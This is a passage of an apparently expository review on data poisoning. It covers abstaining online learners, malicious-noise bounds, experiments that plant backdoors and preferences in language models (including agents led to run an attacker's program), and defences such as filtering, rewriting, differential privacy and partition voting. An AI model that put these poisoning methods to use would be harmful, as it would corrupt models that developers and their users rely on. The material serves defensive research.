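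*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) gives far more useful limits for linear classifiers with a different method, which uses pairs of rules called brackets. One rule in the pair blocks no more than the candidate rule would, and the other blocks no less. Where the two agree, the candidate must agree too, so the pair gives that answer. Where they differ, it abstains. The learner picks a pair at random for each case, favoring pairs that have made fewer mistakes. From time to time it builds new pairs whose two rules differ on very few of the cases seen so far, so they seldom abstain on ordinary ones. With two features and a million rounds, the limits against an adaptive adversary are about 29,000 mistakes and 1,500 wrongful abstentions, with constants dropped again.

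Hidden answers cause a separate difficulty. If nobody reads the messages that a spam filter sets aside, the filter has labels only for the cases it chose to predict. Those cases are a biased selection, so they can't be treated as randomly ordered. Blanchard and colleagues therefore have the learner keep every case without its label, use labels only after mistakes, and start again with the full set of rules at regular intervals. Against an oblivious adversary, this adds wrongful abstentions of order d × log³(2T). For a million rounds and d = 1, that is about 3,000, or three times the 1,000 in the balanced setting, but it becomes negligible by comparison on much longer streams. A system with a mentor who answers after every abstention avoids these extra abstentions.

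### Limits of the model

The model assumes that ordinary use doesn't change. The result for oblivious adversaries relies on a slightly weaker assumption, because it still holds if the adversary also picks the ordinary cases, as long as those arrive in random order. A product that gains a new kind of customer halfway through the year doesn't meet even this condition. The algorithms are also hard to run, because calculating the potential typically takes time that grows exponentially with d. The bounds therefore describe what is possible in principle, and Blanchard and colleagues ask whether efficient versions of the algorithms exist.

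All the limits so far also depend on true labels. Heinzler studied cut-offs when labels are sometimes wrong by chance, so a single answer no longer rules anything out. Montasser lets the adversary choose every label and still gets errors of order T to the power 2/3, or about 10,000 of each kind in a million rounds, before factors that depend on the class. But this counts only mistakes beyond those made by the rule that best fits the labels, and a mistake means disagreeing with the supplied label, even if that label is false. If an adversary falsifies 50,000 labels, a learner that always follows the right rule makes 50,000 mistakes by this measure. If the adversary controls most of the labels, the best-fitting rule may be the one they want the learner to adopt.

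The model also doesn't account for irreversible harm, because it counts every mistake equally. A spam filter can make 48 mistakes and still be useful. If even 1% of a robot's mistakes were fatal, 48 of them would bring a 38% chance of at least one death, and an adversary would look for cases where the danger was greater. The learner that knows the ordinary distribution is especially unsuitable for systems that can cause irreversible harm, because it deliberately guesses when it has the least information. The methods of Plaut and colleagues suit such systems better, because they allow a learner to act only when a case is close to one the mentor has already handled.

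Abstaining on planted cases without penalty is realistic for a processor that can wait for the answer, but not if each abstention goes to a person. On a continuous scale, an adversary who plants 500,000 cases near the right cut-off can make the plain cautious learner abstain on all of them without increasing its penalty in the model. At a minute per case, the mentor would need more than 8,300 hours to answer them, or about four years of full-time work.

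## Measuring how much poison is needed

The limits in the injection model hold no matter how many cases an adversary plants, because every label is true. When the adversary can also falsify labels, a learner's accuracy depends on how much of the data the adversary controls. Theorists have measured that amount as a share of the data since the 1980s, but experiments on language models suggest that for some attacks the number of poisoned documents matters more.

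### The malicious-noise limit

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li consider a learner that receives its training examples one at a time. Each example is honest with probability 1 − η, and with probability η an adversary chooses it, including its label. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of honest examples and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. For nearly every hypothesis class, no learner can guarantee an error rate below η/(1 − η) against this adversary.

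To see why, suppose the right cut-off is either 500 or 501, which differ only on case 500, and that one ordinary message in 99 is case 500. The adversary controls 1% of the training data. Out of 10,000 examples, about 9,900 are honest, and about 100 of those show case 500 with its true label. The adversary uses its 100 examples to show case 500 with the false label. The training data then label case 500 dangerous 100 times and safe 100 times, and they would be exactly the same if the other cut-off were right. Whichever label the learner chooses is wrong under one of the two cut-offs, and its error rate is then 1/99, or about 1.01%.

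The same argument works for any η. The adversary needs a disputed case that makes up η/(1 − η) of ordinary use. Honest examples of it then make up (1 − η) × η/(1 − η) = η of the training data, which is the share the adversary can plant against them. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* states the equivalent result that a learner can't keep its error below ε if the malicious rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For an error of 1%, that rate is about 0.99%.

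Collecting more data doesn't help, because a million examples would give 10,000 labels on each side. Random errors are much easier to overcome. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random, provided the error rate stays clearly below one half. Even if 40% of labels are flipped, with enough examples most of the labels for each case will be correct.

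A learner that may answer at random can halve the malicious-noise limit. If it tosses a coin whenever case 500 comes up, it is wrong on that case half the time under either cut-off, so its error is about 0.505%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that a learner can get arbitrarily close to the halved limit for every class with finite VC dimension d, using a number of examples proportional to d.

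The coin is necessary only when a single case is this common. If all 999 cases were equally common, an adversary with 1% of the data could make cut-offs 500 and 510 indistinguishable by planting false labels on the ten cases between them. The learner could then choose cut-off 505, which is wrong on five cases, or about 0.5% of messages, whichever of the two is correct.

Some adversaries can also pick which honest examples to spoil. They can target a case that makes up 2% of the data and falsify half of its labels, which leaves the learner with the same even split. These are the best error rates a learner can guarantee when η is 1%:

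| What the adversary does | Learner that outputs a fixed rule | Learner that may answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a random 1% of the examples | 1.01% | 0.505% |
| Picks 1% of the honest examples and replaces them | 2% | 1.5%, or 1% if it knows the ordinary distribution |
| Picks 1% of the honest examples and changes their labels | 2% | 1% |

Blanc shows that the learner in the middle row can use a large enough sample of trusted cases, even without labels, instead of a complete description of the ordinary distribution.

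### Why a small average error can mislead

A 1% error rate is an average over ordinary use, so it can be low even when a particular attack always works. In the cut-off example, the learner is right about every message except one kind, which the adversary chose. If case 500 is the message the adversary wants to send, the attack succeeds every time.

An adversary who targets a rarer case needs even less poison. Suppose one in a million ordinary messages is a particular message. Ten million training examples contain about ten honest copies of it, so eleven false copies can outvote them, at a poison rate of about 0.0001%. The learner's average error rises by only one in a million. A test on 10,000 ordinary messages would have a 99% chance of containing no case that reveals the problem.

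Kearns and Li let a learner ignore very rare cases, which is safe only if nobody can deliberately cause them. Balcan and colleagues therefore study an adversary who corrupts the training data to target one particular test case. They show that a learner robust to this adversary is also robust to the adversary in Kearns and Li.

In the extreme case, the honest data contain no examples of the inputs the adversary is targeting. This is normally true of a backdoor trigger, because the adversary can pick a signal that nobody else uses. No honest labels contradict the planted ones, so the malicious-noise limit gives no useful minimum for the poison rate. Experiments must then determine how many poisoned examples a learner needs before it picks up the planted behaviour.

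### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that number of tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

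Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's text with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

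With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected.

Gibberish is a nuisance to users, but an attacker could want far worse. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to test at this stage, because a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse them will often comply without the backdoor. The researchers also didn't put these models through the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

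### A backdoor that takes actions

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later stages of training. The planted behaviour makes an agent run a program of the attacker's choice on the user's computer. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works at a computer's command line, in three stages: imitation of good answers, training on preferred answers to safety questions, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

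They gave each finished agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and let it try each one 32 times. These are the averages over three training runs:

| Model size | Requests on which at least one of 32 tries succeeded | Range across the three runs | Share of single tries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
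| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |

The first column applies to an attacker who reaches many users and needs only one success. The last column applies to a single user making a single request, and even there the largest model ran the attacker's program about half the time. The averages for the two smaller models are rough because their ranges are wide.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%. Results on clean command-line tasks were also close, and the poisoned agents almost never showed the planted behaviour without the trigger.

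The trigger in these results was a kind of text that can appear in a user's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver it. A second version used a rare signal that the attacker must get the agent to read, and it worked much less often, with the rate of success in at least one of 32 tries rising from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5% as model size increased. The form of the poison mattered even more. Documents that described the planted behaviour as a fact produced the 92.7% in the largest model, while sample conversations that demonstrated it produced only 3.2%.

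At 0.1%, the corpus in this attack contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 that Souly and colleagues found were enough to make models produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, usually in a single run. With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded at any model size. With 2,500 documents and the rare signal, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the program at least once in repeated tries on 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of individual tries.

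### What later training did to a planted preference

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments reach a training corpus, also tested how such comments affect a model. Their poison consisted of short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then measured which of two opposite answers had the higher probability under each model. For a model trained without poison, it was the attacker's preferred answer a little over half the time.

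The comment attack could plausibly produce poison rates in this range. If it poisoned 0.13% of documents, its maximum, with one 38-word comment on each 1,000-word page, the poison would make up about 0.005% of the text.

After pretraining at the 0.1% rate, every model favoured the attacker's company about 20 percentage points more often than a clean model did. The researchers then trained the models on clean conversations and safety examples. In the smallest model, 7.4 points of the shift remained (40%). In the two largest, 0.9 and 2.6 points remained (4% and 14%). Later training removed more of the planted preference from larger models, whereas the backdoor studied by Hu and colleagues worked better in larger models.

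Before the later training, poisoned comments formatted as a chat, a labelled question and answer, or plain text shifted the preference by about the same amount. After that training, the plain-text comments had no measurable effect on the two largest models.

### Why the two results differ

The two experiments measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared each model before and after later training, so they could calculate how much of the effect remained. Hu and colleagues couldn't do this meaningfully, because a model fresh from pretraining hasn't yet learned to act as an agent. Their backdoor worked on 30.2% of requests in the largest model after pretraining and on 92.0% after the first later stage. The next two stages changed that rate little at any model size. Larger models may have learned the planted association better initially, or been better at acting on it as agents, without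 retaining it any better.

Counting the backdoor as successful if any of 32 tries works makes it look stronger, but this can't explain the opposite trends, because the share of single tries that succeeded also rose steeply with size.

The later training may explain more, because Graf and colleagues tested the planted preference with ordinary questions, and that training included plenty of ordinary conversation, which may have changed how the models answer such questions in general. Clean training data don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so they don't directly train the model to respond to it differently. But a trigger alone doesn't protect a planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues used the same trigger in their sample conversations, which left almost none of the planted behaviour in the finished agents.

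Souly and colleagues also found that later training could remove a backdoor. They taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same backdoor, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the success rate. This training was aimed at the planted behaviour, though, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so well.

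Variety in the poison is another possible explanation, and I find it the most plausible one on the present evidence.

Hu and colleagues wrote about 500,000 different documents, covering 10,000 topics in 50 styles. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so at the highest poison rate their largest model must have trained on each text thousands of times. A model can learn to reproduce 40 texts without forming a general tendency that survives a change of format. Neither team tested this explanation. To test it, researchers would need to plant both kinds of behaviour in the same models, with equally varied poison and the same later training.

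### Count or rate

In their German experiment, Souly and colleagues tested more directly whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than the poison rate. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from partway through and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Attacks had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the poison rate. The main exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them arrived in the same training step. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned examples.

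The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German on more than 80% of questions containing the trigger after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. If the attack required poisoning a fixed share of the dataset, the larger one would have needed 100 times as many poisoned examples. A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to these results implies an increase of only about 17%, though they warn that other formulas might fit as well.

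*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor that affects how an agent uses its tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half the data, but runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did. Keeping the backdoor hidden also required enough clean data relative to the poison, because with too little the model showed the planted behaviour without the trigger.

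The results of Graf and colleagues also point towards count, at least before later training. They kept the poison rate fixed as their models grew, so larger models saw more poison. At a rate of 0.001%, the shift in preference rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Comparing two of their models at similar counts removes most of the difference:

| Poisoned tokens | Shift in the 65-million-parameter model | Shift in the 709-million-parameter model |
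|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 9.5 points, at a rate of 0.01% | 11.1 points, at a rate of 0.001% |
| About 2.7 million | 18.6 points, at a rate of 0.1% | 17.6 points, at a rate of 0.01% |

Other pairs match less well. At roughly 550,000 poisoned tokens, the shift was 16.0 points in the 150-million-parameter model and 11.2 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

The figure of 250 is not a universal threshold. The number needed ranged from a few dozen for a change of language in fine-tuning to about 1,000 in *SilentCall*, and it depends on the training settings as well as the behaviour. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, changing how strongly the model updates on each example moved the number from 20 to 90. Results from the small runs by Hu and colleagues are even less consistent. With the rare signal and 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of requests in models of 0.6,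 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model had a different amount of clean text, and each figure comes from one run, so these results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data mattered.

The order of the data matters too. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely, but the same clean data mixed in with the poison had little effect. Someone who plants text on the web usually can't choose where in training it will appear.

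### A theory of when clean data dilutes poison

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines how poison affects a model's overall quality on clean text, rather than whether a backdoor works. It analyses a simple learner that estimates many separate features from training examples that each carry information about only one. The effect of the poison depends on the number of clean examples per feature.

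Suppose there are 1,000 features and the poison rate is 0.1%. With 2,000 examples, about two are poisoned. Each probably lands on a different feature, which has only about two clean examples, so the poisoned one makes up about a third of the evidence. The learner gets those two features badly wrong, and the rest are unharmed. With a million examples, about 1,000 are poisoned, or one per feature, but each feature also has about 1,000 clean examples, so the learner gets every feature slightly wrong. In this theory, harm grows with the square of each error, so the total harm is about 220 times smaller than with 2,000 examples, even though the poison rate is the same.

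If the poison count had stayed at two while the clean data grew to a million examples, the harm would have fallen by a factor of about 100,000. So an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, as the members of Poison Fountain do, can't rely on a fixed number of documents.

One version of the theory assumes that the learner limits the influence of extreme examples as well as it can. In that version, a tenfold cut in the poison rate reduces the harm about tenfold when clean data are plentiful, but only about threefold when they are scarce.

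Halder and colleagues don't apply their theory to backdoors, but it suggests why the number of poisoned examples matters there. If the trigger never appears in honest text, no clean examples compete with the poison, however large the corpus gets. When an attack targets general quality, a larger corpus adds competing examples of nearly everything. The planted preferences fall between these cases. A larger corpus has more honest pages about Citroën and Renault, but few of them may compare the two companies as directly as the poison did.

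The theory is exact only for the simple learner. In their own language models, Halder and colleagues found that harm grew as a power of the poison rate, with an exponent that changed with model size and training time. They can derive such a pattern only with extra assumptions about how language models train, and they leave those assumptions for others to establish.

### What is untested at frontier scale

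The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens for Claude Opus 5, at least 38 times as many. If 250 documents were still enough to poison a model trained on that much text, they would make up about 0.000004% of it.

In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 500,000 poisoned documents if the success of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues depends on their number, and about 50 million if it depends on their share of the corpus. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, roughly one in 25, the attacker would have to post about 12.5 million comments in the first case and 1.25 billion in the second. The first would be a very large spam campaign, and the second is probably out of reach for anyone relying on comments. No experiment on this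 backdoor has yet held the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the clean data, with enough repeated runs to tell whether number or share matters.

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. But they are extrapolating a long way from only three sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They also left out a stage that many developers now include between pretraining and later training, in which the model sees a higher proportion of carefully chosen text. Nobody knows whether that stage would weaken a backdoor.

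Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite one study in which backdoors that made a model output gibberish survived, but those that made it comply with harmful requests mostly didn't. In another study they cite, backdoors survived better in larger models, but the researchers had inserted them after pretraining.

All of these experiments planted fairly simple behaviours. An attacker might prefer a coding agent that adds a subtle weakness suited to each program it edits, which the agent couldn't do by repeating something it had memorized. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could plant such a behaviour durably, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

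*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented incident in which a dormant implant led to large-scale destruction by agents. This is weak reassurance, since an untriggered backdoor would leave no incident to document.

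## Keeping manipulated data out and limiting its influence

If a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor regardless of the corpus's size, a developer can't rely on clean data to dilute their effect. The developer can restrict who writes to each channel, filter incoming data, and train in a way that limits how much the remaining poison can change the model.

### Controlling who can write, and when

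A developer first needs a record of where each example came from. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends a signed database that users can add to but not rewrite. Anyone who changes the data signs the change. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and stops if the check fails. A signature identifies the supplier but doesn't show that the example is trustworthy. It mainly helps later, by letting the developer find and remove everything that a hostile supplier provided.

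Fixed snapshots protect against changes after collection. Some image datasets now include digital fingerprints, which stop the attack through lapsed domains. However, a downloader who discards every image that no longer matches its fingerprint also loses images that their owners innocently resized.

For Wikipedia, the agencies suggest copying articles in random order or freezing edits until reviewers have checked them. If a full copy takes 24 hours and editors remove a false statement within ten minutes, a vandal who doesn't know when an article will be copied has about a 0.7% chance of getting each false edit into the copy. Neither method stops a false edit that looks right to the reviewers.

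The open web has no trusted original to compare a page with, and a page can change completely for legitimate reasons. The agencies therefore suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. An adversary must then control many sites, but the developer loses everything that only one site has published. The agencies also advise organizations not to use web-crawled data they can't check. Few developers of language models could follow that advice, since nearly all of a corpus like Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl.

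Graf and colleagues propose narrower measures against planted comments. A developer could strip comments before training, give less weight to pages that let anyone post, or compare two crawls of a page and treat new comments as riskier. Website owners could require accounts and limit how often people post. WordPress runs about 79% of the pages in their sample that accept comments without an account, so a change to its default settings could protect most of them. These measures wouldn't stop a website owner who poisons their own pages.

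Systems that keep learning from their users need to limit how much each user can contribute. According to NIST, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later messages would get through. Others submitted many near-copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, until it misclassified that family of ransomware. Capping the number of submissions from each account makes such attacks harder. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 were enough to promote a falsehood. With a cap of five ratings per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit that many. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open an account. The cap also discards ratings from the most active honest users.

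### Keeping the mentor's answers apart

The guarantees for cautious learners mostly assume that the mentor's answers are true, so a single forged answer can do lasting damage. In the cut-off example, suppose the right cut-off is 500 and an adversary forges an answer that case 300 is dangerous. The learner discards every cut-off above 300, including the right one, and from then on blocks the 200 safe cases from 300 to 499.

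The mentor should therefore have a separate, authenticated channel, and the developer should sign the mentor's answers and store them apart from public ratings. This takes little work because a system has far fewer mentors than users. These measures protect the answers, but the cases users send still affect which questions the mentor is asked. The developer can limit how many queries each account can trigger and have the learner abstain on that account's other doubtful cases. With a limit of ten, an adversary would need 100 accounts to force all 999 queries in the cut-off example. If the learner chooses queries from a pool, choosing some at random also makes the selection harder to manipulate.

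### Filters that catch crude poison

Filters work well against poisoned data that looks strange. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every poisoned example as low quality. The researchers had optimized those examples for their effect on the model and had not tried to disguise them.

NIST describes another method, in which the developer trains the model with and without a new example and rejects the example if it lowers accuracy. This takes a lot of computation because each check involves more training, and it requires clean data for measuring accuracy. Miller and colleagues point out that the harder case is a dataset that contained poison from the start, with no time stamps or records of origin to identify a clean part. A backdoor can also pass the accuracy test because it leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

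Stricter filters remove more honest data. *MemPoison* (2026) tests a filter that rejects notes from an AI agent's memory if their perplexity is above a set limit. With a limit of 200, a crude attack succeeded 59% of the time and the agent's accuracy was 88%. Lowering the limit to 75 stopped the crude attack, but accuracy fell to 72%. The paper's own attack, which uses more natural notes, remained much more effective than the crude one under strict limits.

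Filters that look for clusters of similar examples can also miss poison. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one such filter, CUBE, had almost no effect when the attacker used several triggers, and little effect on clean-label poison. According to NIST, filtering generally works better when poison makes up a large share of the data. An attacker who needs only a few examples is therefore harder to catch.

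### Poison that reads as ordinary text

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested whether filters could catch poison if the defender knew exactly how the attack worked. They prepared it as follows:

1. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer briefly.
2. The teacher answered tens of thousands of everyday requests, such as to explain a technical term or convert a temperature.
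3. The researchers removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns associated with the target. They also removed any in which another model detected even slight approval of it.
4. They trained a "student" model on the remaining answers and asked it 50 questions about its favourites.

One of the surviving answers explains that an API is "a software intermediary". Nothing in it seems to favour the United Kingdom, yet student models trained on such answers often named the planted target as their favourite, while those trained on clean answers almost never did.

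The researchers then gave a filtering model a full description of the attack and its target, but it flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers. A filter based on unusual word frequencies flagged 4.1% to 5.4%, about the same as the 3.6% it flagged in clean data. Both kinds of filter caught every example of an older attack that used a strange trigger word. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the planted favourite after training on the data that remained after each defence.

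| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% of answers at random | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Word-frequency filter that knows the attack | 80% | 88% | 20% | 52% |
| Filtering model that knows the attack | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Rewriting every answer | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

Four statistical filters did no better with a smaller student, GPT-4.1 mini. They convert each example into a list of numbers and remove outliers or suspicious groups. The student still named the planted favourite 30% to 82% of the time, depending on the filter and the target. Even a classifier trained on samples of the poison stopped only the attack that promoted Stalin.

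These tests favoured the attacker in one respect, because the whole training set was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike in Souly and colleagues' study of backdoors. Limiting each supplier's share of the data may therefore protect against this attack better than any of the filters. Draganov and colleagues didn't test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern, and their method has been shown to work only for short answers.

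Planted opinions pass filters because each one looks like thousands of honest comments. If one person writes hundreds of comments recommending Citroën over Renault, a filter that checks one page at a time can't detect that they have the same author.

### Rewriting the data

Rewriting every page with a language model removes odd strings without having to detect them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, it removed nearly all the crude poison but left about two-thirds of planted claims, because a good rewrite keeps the meaning. If the same share of planted comments survived, their ceiling of 0.13% of the corpus would fall to about 0.085%, still more than Wikipedia's share.

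For backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests, the harmful answer survived in 70% of the rewritten documents, but the trigger seldom did. Rewriting can therefore break the link between the trigger and the answer while leaving the harmful text in the corpus. An attacker could respond by choosing an ordinary phrase or topic as the trigger, which a rewrite is more likely to preserve.

To rewrite the whole corpus, the developer has to run a language model over it, which gives adversaries another way to influence the training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, a teacher model passed on a preference through answers that never mentioned it. A compromised rewriting model might do the same on every page it rewrites.

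### Limiting extreme examples

If poisoned data gets past these defences, robust estimation during training limits the effect of extreme examples. Suppose a learner estimates a typical value from 100 reports, of which 95 are honest and spread evenly from 40 to 60, and five are poisoned and give a value of 1,000. The plain average is 97.5. If the learner drops the five highest and five lowest reports, the average of the rest is about 50.5. An adversary who knows this can report 60 instead, but still can't move the result much more than half a point from the honest average of 50.

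In training, the equivalent is a trimmed loss, which ignores the examples that the model currently fits worst. This assumes that poison is harder to fit than honest data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested a similar filter on an attack that teaches a model to refuse requests on chosen topics. The training set had 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the worst-fitting half removed only 48% of the poison, so the poison rate rose to 1.04%. The paper suggests that the planted refusals weren't unusually hard to fit because the model could already refuse requests.

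Some developers train one model across many participants, who keep their data and send only proposed changes to the model. The central server can reject changes that differ too much from the others. NIST reports that determined attackers evade such rules by designing harmful changes that satisfy them. Robust methods also can't overcome the malicious-noise limit of Kearns and Li.

### Differential privacy

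Differential privacy limits the influence of every example, whether or not it looks unusual. During training, the developer caps how far one example can move the model and adds random noise. Changing one example can then multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is the guarantee's parameter, and changing k examples can multiply it by at most e^(kε).

Suppose that training on clean data has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a model with a certain fault. If ε is 0.01, 250 poisoned examples can raise that chance at most 12-fold, to about 0.12%. If ε is 1, which privacy researchers usually consider strong protection, the limit exceeds 100% with only ten poisoned examples, so the guarantee no longer restricts the attacker. A smaller ε requires more noise, which NIST warns may make the model less accurate.

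Another gap is that an attacker can make a language model memorize other people's private records without seeing them, as *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes. In one version, ten participants train a model together, and one hostile participant exposes the others' private data. The attack still worked with as much noise as developers could add while keeping the model useful. According to the paper, this is because differential privacy limits each record's effect on the model's parameters but not the geometry of the loss surface, which describes how the model's errors change as those parameters change. The attack steals data and doesn't change answers, so it doesn't contradict the calculation above. But a developer can't assume that differential privacy will keep training data secret from someone who can also poison the model.

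### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Partition voting gives a certificate without adding noise. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and uses the answer that most models choose. A poisoned example affects only the part containing it, as long as adding it doesn't move other examples between parts.

Suppose the training data is split into 1,000 parts, with one model trained on each. To decide what to do with a message, 700 models vote to block it, 250 vote to allow it, and 50 choose a third option, such as asking a person. In the worst case, one poisoned example completely controls the model trained on its part. If that model switches from "block" to "allow", the lead of 450 shrinks by two. After 225 switches, the vote is tied at 475 each, so the adversary needs at least 225 poisoned examples to change the result. In general, k poisoned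 examples can't change the result if the lead is at least 2k + 1.

This number is close to the numbers of poisoned examples used in the experiments. It is higher than the 50 to 90 examples that planted a language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo and the roughly 210 comparisons that corrupted a reward model, but slightly lower than the 250 documents that made models produce gibberish.

The comparison is too pessimistic in two ways. If the 250 documents land at random, they reach only about 221 parts, because some parts get more than one. About 155 of those parts would have voted to block the message, so even if each document controlled its part's vote, "block" would still win by about 545 to 416. A single document also seldom controls a model. If each part's model needed 250 poisoned documents, overturning the vote would take at least 56,250. Nobody has shown that models trained on such small parts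 need 250 each, so a defender can rely only on the certified 224.

### Whether voting is affordable for large models

Partition voting adds little to the compute needed for training, since each model sees only its own part of the data, but the resulting models are weak, which is a bigger problem. Splitting a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into 1,000 parts leaves 10 billion for each model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that supports a model with about 500 million parameters, smaller than any of the models Souly and colleagues trained from scratch on poisoned data. The developer would then have to run all 1,000 models for every answer. Applying this method to a frontier model would give up most of the benefit of its size.

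Fine-tuning is more promising, because every voter can start from the same capable model. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100, one for each voter. In the median test case, an adversary would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system choose a different tool. The highest possible figure with 500 voters is about 250, so nearly all of them must have agreed.

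The voters chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Training and setting up all 500 took less than two hours on a single processor, but answering one request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the voters in parallel on enough processors would bring that back to 0.3 seconds. Training only the last three layers of each voter made answers about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of poisoned examples needed fell to 163.

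Longer text is harder to protect, because changing one word affects all the words after it. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish two guarantees. Stability means poisoned data can't change the answer at all, and validity means it can't produce a particular harmful answer. In advice on cleaning a kitchen, a different opening word is harmless, but a recommendation to mix bleach with ammonia is dangerous. Validity allows harmless changes of wording, so it is usually easier to certify.

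They also tested voting on human preference data split into only 20 parts, which gives too few voters to certify an answer against more than nine poisoned examples. Against nine, the basic method guaranteed the first token for 10% to 46% of requests, depending on the model, and ruled out a particular harmful first token for 26% to 55%.

Voting stopped actual attacks much better than these figures suggest. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the most successful attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model but 5.7% of the time on the 20 voters. The certificate can't explain this, because the attack used far more than nine examples. It may be because each voter saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which would matter if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

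The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. If the original model already contains a backdoor, every voter inherits it, and they may all output the attacker's answer.

### Predictions that state how much corruption they can withstand

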